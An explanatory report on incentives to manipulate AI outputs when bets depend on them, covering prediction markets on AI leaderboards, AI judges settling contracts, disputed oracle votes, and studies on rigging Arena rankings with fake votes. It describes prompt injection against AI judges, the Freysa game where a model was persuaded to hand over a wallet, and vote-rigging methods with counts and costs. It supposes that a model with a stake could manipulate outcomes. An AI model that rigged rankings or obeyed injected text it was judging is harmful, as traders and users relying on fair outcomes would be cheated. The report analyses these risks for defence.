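# Incentives to manipulate AI outputs when bets or contracts depend on them

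## How money comes to depend on an AI model's output

Some payments now depend on an AI model's output or on how people rate that output. Traders bet on which company's model will top a public ranking. Researchers and investors propose having a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, decide who has won a bet or fulfilled a contract. Businesses pay to influence what chatbots tell their users. These arrangements give people a financial reason to influence a model's output, and those who rely on that output often cannot see who has such a reason or how much money is at stake.

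Much of the betting takes place on prediction markets, exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. The two largest are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). Bets on AI make up a small part of this, at around $20 million in August 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses*.

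### How a $1 contract works

*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, describes a hypothetical contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall on New York City on a given day. If a participant buys it for 75 cents and 10 inches fall, the buyer receives $1, a profit of 25 cents, and the holder of the opposite ("no") side receives nothing. If no more than 8 inches fall, the buyer loses the 75 cents. A trader's position is the set of contracts the trader holds, which determines the outcome from which the trader profits.

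The price also works as a forecast. Someone who thinks the event more likely than the price implies expects to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it less likely expects to gain by selling, so the price settles where buying and selling balance. Traders therefore read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these exchanges, endorses that reading in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported it. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* gives conditions under which the price equals traders' average belief, and shows that the price is usually close to that average in a broad class of models. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs differ. A price is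 therefore better understood as a summary of traders' beliefs than as a measured probability.

Traders can profit before the outcome is decided. Foster McCoy, a day trader profiled in the Hindustan Times article, bought thousands of contracts on Google's Gemini being the "Best AI This Month" at around 40 cents each. Other people then bought the same contract, the price rose, and he sold at 87 cents.

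### Settlement and oracles

Settlement, which platforms also call "resolution", is the decision on what happened and the payment that follows. The settlement source is the website, measurement, person or model whose statement decides the payment. A trader in a snowfall contract is therefore betting on what the settlement source will report about the snow. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that if traders expect a distorted ruling, the price mixes the probability of the event with guesses about the ruling.

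Kalshi's own staff settle its contracts by checking each outcome against sources fixed in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases (Kota 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Polymarket pays out through software on a blockchain. This software cannot look up facts itself, because every computer on the network has to repeat the calculation and get the same result, and a live web page may change between runs. It therefore relies on an oracle, a system that reports facts about the world to a contract that software executes.

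Polymarket gets asset prices from Chainlink, an oracle that combines data from many exchanges into one figure. For questions that no data feed can answer, it uses UMA, where anyone may propose an outcome by putting down a bond, a deposit they can lose. The proposal becomes final if nobody objects within a set period of between two hours and two days. Kota reports that only about 1.5% of proposals meet an objection. An objector must also post a bond, and holders of UMA's digital token then vote on the dispute, with each vote weighted by the tokens behind it. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the proposal is overturned if at least half of the weight favours doing so. Token holders may have money on the question they are deciding.

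An AI judge is a language model whose answer settles a bet or contract, or whose score for a piece of work affects the pay for it. AI judges are appealing because they can read a rule in ordinary English, compare it with news reports and give an answer for very little money. Data feeds are quick and cheap but handle only structured facts such as prices and sports scores, while human panels can deal with ambiguity but take days and cost more.

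### Three arrangements

Money depends most directly on a model when people bet on the model's rank or score. One Polymarket contract pays according to which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Castle, a company that sells bot detection, "best" means first place on the text leaderboard of a site called Arena at noon Eastern Time on December 31. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by users' votes or test scores. On Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them.

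A trader can influence such a ranking by casting or buying votes, and needs no connection to any AI company. A model developer can also vote for its own model, train it to produce the style of answer that voters like, or choose which version to enter. The leaderboard's operator decides which votes to throw out. Snail Mail's *Prediction Markets 2.0*, an essay on investing, proposes a variant in which traders bet on how a named model will answer an exact question on a future date. The developer would almost completely control the result, because it could retrain the model or change its instructions before that date.

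In another arrangement, an AI model decides how a contract is settled. Hall proposes that whoever creates the contract should record the exact model and prompt on a blockchain before trading opens. Anyone can then inspect both and decline to trade. Traders who want a particular ruling would have to influence what the model reads, for example by planting stories in the news sources that the prompt lists, or influence its training data long in advance. They could also try prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. When an AI model scores paid work, the worker has a similar motive to influence the result and also writes the text that the model reads.

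Hall points out that a model owns no tokens and can't be bribed, which is an advantage over a token vote. But the people who choose and run the model can still have a stake in the outcome or be bribed. Whoever writes the contract chooses the model and the prompt, and may have tested privately how that combination rules on borderline cases. The company that hosts the model could run a different version from the one in the record. Hall argues that traders who know the model can allow for its quirks in the price, but this holds only if the contract's writer doesn't know those quirks better than everyone else.

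In the remaining arrangement, the model's answer or advice is valuable in itself, so no bet is needed. When shoppers ask a chatbot which running shoe to buy, a shoe company could pay the chatbot's operator for a mention, or publish many web pages that the model is likely to read. An adviser who sells AI-generated forecasts or recommendations might slant them towards whatever brings in the larger fee. A service provider might charge for an expensive model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. Gensyn, a company that builds blockchain systems for AI, sees the same exposure wherever a decision depends on an automated judgment, and gives résumé screening and content moderation appeals as examples.

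The model itself is also a possible manipulator, though under narrower conditions. It needs something that works as a stake, either an account it trades with or a training process that rewards it by a score its own answers can influence. A model that only reads evidence and returns a verdict has neither.

### Inside knowledge and false prices

Changing an outcome is different from knowing it early. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that platforms this year caught George Santos, a former member of Congress, with a bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, which he could make come true by staying at home. It also mentions two people whose advantage was information: a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the operator of President Trump's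 teleprompter, who profited from the text of his prepared remarks. An advisory from the CFTC's enforcement staff, which Dechert summarises, also lists the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty separately from fraud and manipulation.

An AI company employee who knows that a strong new model will appear before the leaderboard deadline has inside knowledge, while one who can bring the release forward controls the outcome. The Hindustan Times article describes a Harvard student who has neither advantage, because he looks for signs of the next Gemini model in public code, which anyone could search.

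Insider trading and manipulation also affect the forecast differently. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want the information, because it should make prices more accurate. Semafor's *View* sees a tension for the platforms, which want both accurate odds and large trading firms, but the firms stay away if they suspect that insiders are on the other side. A manipulated market can also look accurate, because the manipulator buys, the price rises, and the event then happens. But someone who used that price to find out which model users prefer would only find out which model somebody had paid to promote.

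A trader can also profit by moving a contract's price without affecting the outcome. The trader buys, spreads a false story, and sells to people who believe it. A 21-year-old was suspected of this in August 2026 after he published invented election polls under the name of a nonexistent company. He denied any interest in betting. Boise State Public Radio, citing two people with knowledge of his trades, reports that Kalshi found no bets by him on those races, while Polymarket was still checking its anonymous overseas platform. Prices on AI contracts can jump without any change in the models. After Elon Musk praised his company's Grok chatbot in a string of posts in August 2025, the contract on Grok rose more than 500% within hours and then lost nearly all of that gain.

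Economists have mostly not worried about this kind of interference. In the literature that Dai and colleagues review, traders in laboratory markets expected biased orders and discounted them, and attempts to move prices in real markets had only brief effects. In one theoretical model, manipulators even make prices more accurate, because their losing trades increase the reward for being well informed. These findings assume that traders can't control the event they are betting on. If someone holding a contract can change what the settlement source reports, other traders have no reason to correct the price, because betting on the "true" leader of a rigged leaderboard loses money.

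### When an attack pays

Let N be the number of contracts a trader holds, c the average price paid for each, q the chance of winning after the attack, and K the cost of the attack. Each contract returns $1 with probability q, so the expected profit is

N × (q − c) − K

and the attack pays when this is above zero. For an attack by bots on an online ranking, Castle lists the costs as automation, accounts, devices, proxy connections that disguise where traffic comes from, and ways past identity checks. K also includes expected penalties, meaning each possible penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The risk that the leaderboard's operator discovers the fake votes in time and deletes them belongs in q, and should not enter the sum twice.

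A trader who buys 100,000 contracts at 20 cents each spends $20,000. If each contract pays $1 and the true chance of a payout is 20%, the expected payout is also $20,000, so the trader expects to break even. An attack that raises the chance to 70% raises the expected payout to $70,000, a gain of $50,000 before subtracting K, the cost of the attack. The trader still has a 30% chance of losing both the $20,000 and K.

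The example overstates the attacker's profit, because nobody can buy that many contracts at the opening price. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers and shows other traders that someone is eager to buy. Suppose the price rises steadily from 20 cents by 4 cents for every 10,000 contracts the trader buys, and q stays at 70%.

| Contracts bought | Price of the last one | Average price c | Gain before K |
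|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $30,000 |
| 125,000 | $0.70 | $0.45 | $31,250 |
| 150,000 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $30,000 |

The same 100,000 contracts now bring in $30,000. The gain peaks when the last contract costs exactly q, since any further contract costs more than it is worth. If the price starts at p and rises by s dollars per contract, the largest possible gain is (q − p)² / 2s. An attack that costs more than this is not worthwhile, however many contracts the attacker buys. Doubling s halves the largest possible gain to $15,625. Purchases of this size are large for some real markets. Dai and colleagues report that about 105,000 contracts change hands in the median round of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract.

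The ceiling is less strict than the algebra suggests. A trader can buy contracts gradually over several weeks. If several exchanges settle contracts by the same leaderboard, the trader can profit on all of them from one attack and bear the cost K only once. A trader who already owns N contracts can ignore their purchase price, and will attack whenever N times the increase in the chance of winning exceeds K.

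Close contests raise the risk because a small push then changes q by a lot. The model in Dai and colleagues quantifies this for contracts on an asset's price, and the same reasoning applies to a ranking. Suppose an AI model leads its rival by x points (negative if it trails), and chance will shift that lead by up to e points in either direction before the reading, with every amount equally likely. If x is between -e and e, the model's chance of finishing first is 1/2 + x/(2e). With e at 5 points, a model that trails by 3 has a 20% chance, and fake votes worth 5 points would put it 2 ahead and raise its chance to 70%. If it trails by 12, the same votes leave it 7 behind, still with no chance. In the Bitcoin data, last-moment orders rose after the five-minute contract launched, and the rise was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of rounds that were near even just before the close as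 in the other rounds.

An exact deadline helps an attacker because the manipulation has to last only until the result is read. If a market settles at noon, fake votes can affect the outcome even if the leaderboard removes them two days later. Under the rules of the end-2026 market, as reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, an exact tie can come down to alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI. An attacker can therefore calculate how large a lead is necessary. Settling on an average over a period makes manipulation more expensive. When Polymarket began to settle its Bitcoin contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, a push in the final ten seconds could move the result by only a sixth as much, and Dai and colleagues found that the signs of manipulation largely disappeared.

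K stays low when inputs are cheap. Votes on a website cost little to produce, and anyone can spread them over many accounts, whereas ratings in an app store may require real devices and payment methods. Attackers can also reuse much of what they pay for. Castle expects them to keep pools of old, ordinary-looking accounts and use them whenever a suitable market opens, which spreads the cost over many bets. Castle sells protection against such accounts, so it has an interest in the prediction, but the arithmetic is sound. Spending $40,000 on accounts is too much for a single bet with a ceiling of $31,250, but easily worthwhile over five such bets.

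## Reported cases of disputed and manipulated settlements

### Markets on AI models

Betting on AI was growing fast and reached about $20 million in August 2025. Kalshi's AI volume was then ten times what it had been at the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. The published figures for 2026 cover single markets, not the whole category. The largest is for Kalshi's market on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026, where trading had passed $8.7 million by August 14, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). On Polymarket, about $2.03 million had been traded by mid-June on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month, according to a side list on Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model for coding*.

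Other markets are much smaller. A Polymarket contract on the best coding model in March 2026 drew $106,000 in trading volume from 292 traders. These totals run from the day each market opened, so they don't add up to a monthly figure. They also count a contract each time it changes hands, so they overstate what traders stand to lose at settlement.

The markets settle on narrower criteria than their titles suggest. Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of the year pays according to the Arena leaderboard, so popularity doesn't count. In mid-August, its traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance of winning and ChatGPT 14.5%, although ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users.

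Polymarket's end-2026 market also uses Arena. According to the rules reproduced by Polymarket Explorer, it goes by the "Rank" column with style control off. Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the advantage voters tend to give to long or heavily formatted answers, so without it a model can gain rank through presentation alone. Polymarket ran a parallel market for June 2026 with style control on, which Polymarket Explorer lists as *Which company has top AI model end of June*, so the same votes could affect payouts in both markets.

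The rule for ties has changed. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October* gives the October 2025 version, in which the highest Arena score won and alphabetical order settled any tie. The 2026 rules compare rank first, then Arena score, including decimals that the page doesn't display, and then alphabetical order. A lead too small for visitors to see can therefore decide the market. If Arena is offline at noon, the market stays open and settles on the first check after the site returns. If Arena never returns, Polymarket will use another source, which the rules don't name.

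A third kind of Arena market pays "yes" if any model reaches a stated score at any time before the end of 2026, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*. Someone who wanted to push a model above that score could choose when to do it, and the wording doesn't require the score to stay there. By May, 378 traders had traded only $89,000 in this market.

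Kalshi also runs a market on LiveBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by test scores. Kalshi's contract terms, *CODINGMODEL*, base the payout on which company's model has the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. Polymarket's version, described in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Z.ai have the best AI model for coding on March 31*, uses the same column two hours later and treats ties differently.

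| | Polymarket on Arena | Polymarket on LiveBench | Kalshi on LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of reading (Eastern) | noon | noon | 10:00 a.m. |
| Tie for first | Arena score, then alphabetical order | alphabetical order | tied companies share the $1 |
| No reading possible | wait for the site to return | wait for the site to return | Kalshi decides under its rulebook |

If Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on LiveBench all morning, a "yes" contract on either company pays 50 cents on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the Anthropic contract pays a dollar and the OpenAI contract pays nothing.

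Kalshi's terms exclude any revision that LiveBench makes after the reading. They also set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per contract for each member. On US exchanges, such a level is usually looser than a fixed cap, but the exchange may question a trader who exceeds it or order the trader to stop buying. The brokerage Robinhood said in *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, its listing for a LiveBench market that ended on January 1, 2026, that payout usually comes within an hour of the result.

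Fake accounts can't manipulate LiveBench, because it doesn't use votes. Its operators also rewrite the questions from time to time so that models can't score well by memorising answers. To manipulate the result, a trader would need help from a developer willing to train a model for the test, or from someone who runs the test. The race was fairly close in late August 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's best model had 83.94, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Kalshi's traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight forecasters gave it a median chance of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%.

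The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company Kalshi doesn't list, in which case all nine existing "yes" contracts would pay nothing. This is plausible, since Abacus.AI, which has no contract, held fifth place with a model it had adapted from another company's.

### No confirmed case on an AI leaderboard

No confirmed case is known of anyone manipulating votes, test scores or a model's answers to win a bet on an AI leaderboard. Castle names the Arena market as a plausible target but describes no attack on it. Researchers have shown in simulations that rigged votes could change Arena's ranking, but their work does not show whether any trader has rigged them. The profits traders describe have ordinary explanations. Foster McCoy, a day trader, made about $10,000 on Gemini contracts he bought in August 2025 because he noticed that others were misreading a ranking that seemed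 to favour OpenAI's new GPT-5.

However, at least one person has won money by persuading a model to release it. In November 2024, the developers of the game Freysa gave a language model control of a cryptocurrency wallet and instructed it never to send the money to anyone. Players paid a fee for each message they sent, which rose from about $10 to about $450, and most of each fee went into the wallet. The model refused the first 481 requests, but the 482nd message succeeded and its sender received the full balance of about $47,000.

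The winner did not cheat, since the object of the game was to persuade the model, but the result still matters for contracts that an AI judge settles. The model resisted 99.8% of attempts, but one failure was enough to lose everything, and players could learn from earlier failed messages. A judge that gives a single verdict doesn't allow 482 tries. However, if the exact model and prompt are public, as Andrew Hall's proposal requires, a trader could make those tries in private and submit only the version that works.

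### Tampering with the settlement source

The June 2026 Spotify case is the closest known parallel to an attack on Arena, because ordinary users' activity produces the rankings on both. Kalshi had a market on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would reach number one on Spotify's US chart before the end of the month. Traders put the chance at about 2.5%. Streams of his song "Earrings" then rose suddenly, the song briefly reached first place on the daily chart, and Kalshi settled the market based on that chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song to fourth.

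Castle estimates that buyers of the unlikely outcome could have made around 20 times their stake, which corresponds to an average price of about 5 cents. Spotify's correction is good evidence that the streams were fake, but no public evidence connects them to anyone who held the contract or suggests that Todd or his team took part. People also buy fake streams to collect royalties or to get a song recommended, so the bet is only one possible motive. The correction came too late to affect the payout. A similar correction would also come too late in Kalshi's LiveBench market, where later revisions are disregarded under the rules.

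In the Ukraine war map case, someone changed the settlement source directly. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad paid according to an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. The institute acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map on the night of November 15, 2025, and said that it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. Hall, writing for a16z crypto, describes the claim that the edit was made to influence the contract as an allegation. The institute's statement confirms the edit, but nobody has publicly proved the motive.

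A market on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor. In April 2026 the sensor gave readings that didn't match any other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000, according to Gensyn. Authorities were looking into whether someone had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a tool as simple as a hairdryer. The sensor could also have malfunctioned, and the trader could have won by luck. If someone did tamper with it, the attack cost very little compared with the payout, because only one sensor had to be manipulated.

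A settlement source can also produce a strange result without any interference, so a surprising settlement is weak evidence of manipulation. In November 2025 traders bet on when the US government shutdown would end, and the contract paid according to the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages federal staff. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update its website until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

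When a contract settles on a market price, a trader can move that price by trading. Lending contracts on blockchains have the same weakness. In October 2022, in the largest of these cases by dollar amount, an attacker bought up a thinly traded token called MANGO, which raised its price, and then borrowed about $114 million from one such contract against heavily overvalued tokens.

Dai and colleagues found last-moment orders on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, around Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports their estimate that this trading shifted roughly $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders across about 16,000 contracts over two months. That averages only about $80 per contract, too little for any single one to have made the news. The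 evidence is a pattern across thousands of contracts, and no culprit has been named.

### Disputed votes at UMA

In other cases the dispute was over the ruling, and nobody had tampered with the evidence. Polymarket has left such questions to UMA since 2022 and states in its terms of use that it "is not responsible for any disputes" about how contracts settle.

UMA lets people challenge a proposed outcome twice before the question goes to token holders, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Voters submit hidden votes and reveal them later so that latecomers can't copy an early majority. Those in the minority lose a small share of their staked tokens. This penalty discourages careless voting, but it also gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even if they believe a different one is correct. Voters can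 also learn what others think. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

Many disputes begin with unclear wording. A trader from British Columbia bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire, and Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. He read the rules and disagreed, but the final decision belonged to UMA's voters. More than $6 million had been traded on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The payout could have depended on whether the market was settled by official information or by a consensus of credible reporting.

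#### The minerals deal

The vote that critics most often call manipulation concerned a contract on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. UMA's voters ruled "yes" although no deal existed, and $7 million in bets settled on that ruling. Gensyn says one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens "forced" the result. News reports at the time said the holder had cast a quarter of the votes in that dispute, through three accounts, which is far fewer tokens than a quarter of all UMA tokens.

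On either reading, a quarter of the votes is less than the half that UMA requires, so other voters must have sided with the large holder. They may have had bets of their own, expected that side to win or misjudged the question. Polymarket conceded that the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the rules but gave no refunds. The ruling was wrong, but the record doesn't establish that the large holder manipulated the result, which would require proof of a matching bet or an agreement with others.

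#### The Zelensky suit

Traders bet far more money on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC, the *New York Post* and other outlets called a suit. A first proposal settled the market as "yes", but after nine days and several disputes, UMA's voters changed the result to "no".

The case for "no" had some support. UMA had settled a similar market in May by finding that a comparable outfit worn by Zelensky was not a suit, and a voter with no bet could have followed that precedent. Hall's complaint is that if large token holders may rule on contracts they have bet on, the losers have reason to distrust even a fair decision. The public evidence shows a disagreement over the meaning of "suit" and a voting system that permits conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that those conflicts decided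 the vote.

The market's total volume was $242 million, and more than 57% of it came in the last six days, after the question should have been closed, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. On those figures, traders exchanged about $138 million after the photographs were public. They could learn little more about the outfit, so they were mostly betting on how UMA would rule. The delay gave anyone with influence over the vote more time to trade on that advantage.

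#### The Strategy market

The largest dispute since then was over whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. About $85 million was at issue. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that UMA's voters decided on "no" with 98.6% of the voting power. Traders protested on social media. A margin that wide could mean that the rules clearly favoured "no", or it could reflect the penalty for ending up in the minority, which pushes hesitant voters towards the expected winner.

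### Who votes

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* matched blockchain records of UMA votes with Polymarket accounts. The article, by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, counted more than 1,150 disputed bets since January, which already exceeded the total for 2025. Its main findings, as summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, are these:

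- At least 60% of active UMA voters have direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets hold more than half of the voting power.

In a separate analysis, *Nine crypto whales dominate Polymarket disputes worth billions*, Bloomberg concluded that nine anonymous wallets effectively control the most contested outcomes. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over the past year. In April 2026, UMA's process decided 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. Gensyn, which wrongly credits the nine-wallet finding to the *Journal*, says the wallets hold nearly half of all voting power and were on the winning side of almost every dispute.

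That winning record does not by itself show manipulation. Voters who together hold nearly half the weight will usually win when they agree, whether they are right or wrong, and also when most disputes have an obvious answer. It would be alarming if the same wallets had won many votes that went against the plain facts, as in the minerals case, but the totals don't show how often that happened.

The one-in-five figure probably understates how many disputes had an interested voter, because a token holder can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to the voting one. It may also overstate the harm, since a dispute counts even if its only interested voter had a tiny bet and negligible voting weight. A better test would check whether voters with bets chose the side they had bet on more often than other voters in the same dispute chose that side. If they did, the next step would be to recount the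 dispute without their votes and see whether the outcome changed.

An earlier DL News analysis of who won disputed markets found that prominent members of a Discord group for Polymarket traders had won thousands of dollars in them and had rarely lost. One member was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets. He denied wrongdoing and said that members regularly disagreed about outcomes. DL News could not verify the accusations that had prompted its analysis. The wins could have come from coordinated voting or from studying UMA's past rulings to predict the next one.

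### Undetected and failed attempts

These cases came to light because Spotify and the Institute for the Study of War corrected their own data, other weather sources had different readings from the Paris sensor, and UMA's votes are on a public blockchain and drew loud complaints from losing traders. An attack on Arena might not be exposed in any of these ways. A small shift in a close race could pass for ordinary voting, and there is no second source to check the ranking against. If Arena found the manipulated votes and quietly deleted them, the public would not know about the attack.

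Failed attempts are missing for similar reasons. A trader who pays for votes that a filter removes, or whose model still finishes second, has lost money and has no motive to mention it. Without a count of failures, nobody can work out how often attacks succeed or whether they are profitable on average. The known cases are not a representative sample, because reporters notice large sums and odd details, such as a hairdryer or a $242 million argument about a suit, and not an $80 loss on a five-minute Bitcoin contract.

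Suspected manipulation is hard to prove because the evidence is split across sites. Arena can see votes but not the voters' bets. Kalshi can look up a suspect's trades, and Polymarket's US app verifies identity, according to Boise State Public Radio, but traders on Polymarket's larger overseas platform can stay anonymous. To show that a trader rigged a leaderboard, an investigator would have to link an account on one site to a wallet on another.

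Statistics can partly make up for this. In the Bitcoin study, thousands of near-identical contracts made a small pattern visible. But Polymarket's main Arena market settles only once a month, and a dozen results a year would be too few for the same method to tell interference in two or three of them from chance.

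## Experiments on moving an AI leaderboard

Researchers have added fake votes to copies of Arena's past records to estimate how many it would take to change the site's ranking. Many of their papers use the site's earlier names, Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena converts paired votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that links the gap between two ratings to the chance that one competitor beats the other. On the 400-point scale that Arena borrowed from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

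P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%. Arena's software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely and sorts the models by rating.

Small leads correspond to very small differences in win rate. As an idealised illustration rather than a published estimate, suppose a model has 20,000 votes, has won half of them, and faces only opponents whose ratings equal its own and stay fixed. It needs a win rate of 50.72% to gain 5 points. If an attacker adds w fake wins, the rate becomes (10,000 + w) / (20,000 + w), which reaches 50.72% when w is about 290. The number of fake wins needed grows in proportion to the votes a model already has, so a model with 60,000 votes would need about 880.

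An attacker would have to go through roughly 29,000 battles to get 290 fake wins onto the real site. Arena chooses the two models in each battle, and with more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appears in only about 1% of battles. The attacker also has to recognise the target from its writing, because the names are hidden, and the site's filters may throw out some of the votes.

### Estimates from simulated votes

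Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, studied both recognising a model's answers and voting on them. They trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on sample answers from 22 models. With well-chosen questions, it recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy. They then used about 1.67 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the classifier detects the target model. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include questions the attacker submits without voting.

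| Simulated move | Fake votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A trader can win a bet on first place by lifting the runner-up or pushing the leader down, and each took fewer than 700 votes in this simulation. Some other one-place moves in the paper's table took more than 1,000 votes, although the text gives that number as the upper limit for any such move. Lifting GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125, partly because GPT-4o already had more than 77,000 votes.

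An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes about 99% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use those other battles. Arena calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position. If a close rival loses to a weak model, its rating falls and the target may overtake it.

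Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Across their main test models, 5,000 rigged votes raised the average rank from 92nd to 87th, and 20,000 raised it to 82nd. Voting only on the target's own battles gained at most one place with 5,000 votes and five with 20,000. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, so their totals correspond to Huang and colleagues' interactions. They write in their abstract that "hundreds of new votes" can improve a ranking, but their table of results by vote count starts at 5,000.

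Models near the top moved much less. In another test on 22 models, the two versions of the method raised models by about two places on average. Under both versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth, while GPT-4o rose from third to second under only one. An attack that lifts an obscure model by ten places doesn't help someone betting on first place. But a later study, *InterPol* (2026), estimated that an attacker could move a fifth-placed model to first with 45,800 interactions by voting only for that model, or with 22,200 by also voting against the models above it.

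The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), traced the weakness to the voting method. A Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, an election system in which a candidate earns points for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking weak candidates above it, and a party can gain by entering extra candidates. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence of both tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

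They tested similar tactics on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. Rigged votes equal to less than 2% of the total lifted many models two or three places, and 10% lifted one model 20 places. An attacker could also vote honestly but ask only questions that suit the target, for example in a language it handles better than its rivals. This raised models by up to 15 places and sometimes worked with as few as 500 added battles. A developer could get a similar effect by entering copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Combining copies with favourable questions produced a rise of up to 45 places. Models just below a tight cluster were among the easiest to move, because a small gain in rating carries them past several competitors.

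### What defences add to the cost

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into parts. Leaving aside penalties, the K of the profit condition is

K = (N/m) × a + N × b + d

where N is the number of actions, m the most that one account may perform, a the price of an account, b the cost of each action and d the cost of building the classifier. The ratio N/m is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. With no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so K is roughly the price of the classifier, which they put at $440 at most. Arena never lacked defences entirely. It already had bot detection and limits on how fast an account could act, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA puzzles when the paper appeared.

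Requiring logins deters attackers more when the site also limits interactions per account. If the limit were 100, an attacker would need 450 accounts to produce the 45,000 interactions that lifted the runner-up to first. In the earlier example of a trader whose purchases push up the price, the largest possible gain was $31,250, so accounts would have to cost about $69 each to make the attack unprofitable. With a limit of 20, the attacker would need 2,250 accounts, and about $14 each would be enough. These limits are hypothetical. A real limit that tight would also stop some enthusiastic honest users, and identity checks burden users too.

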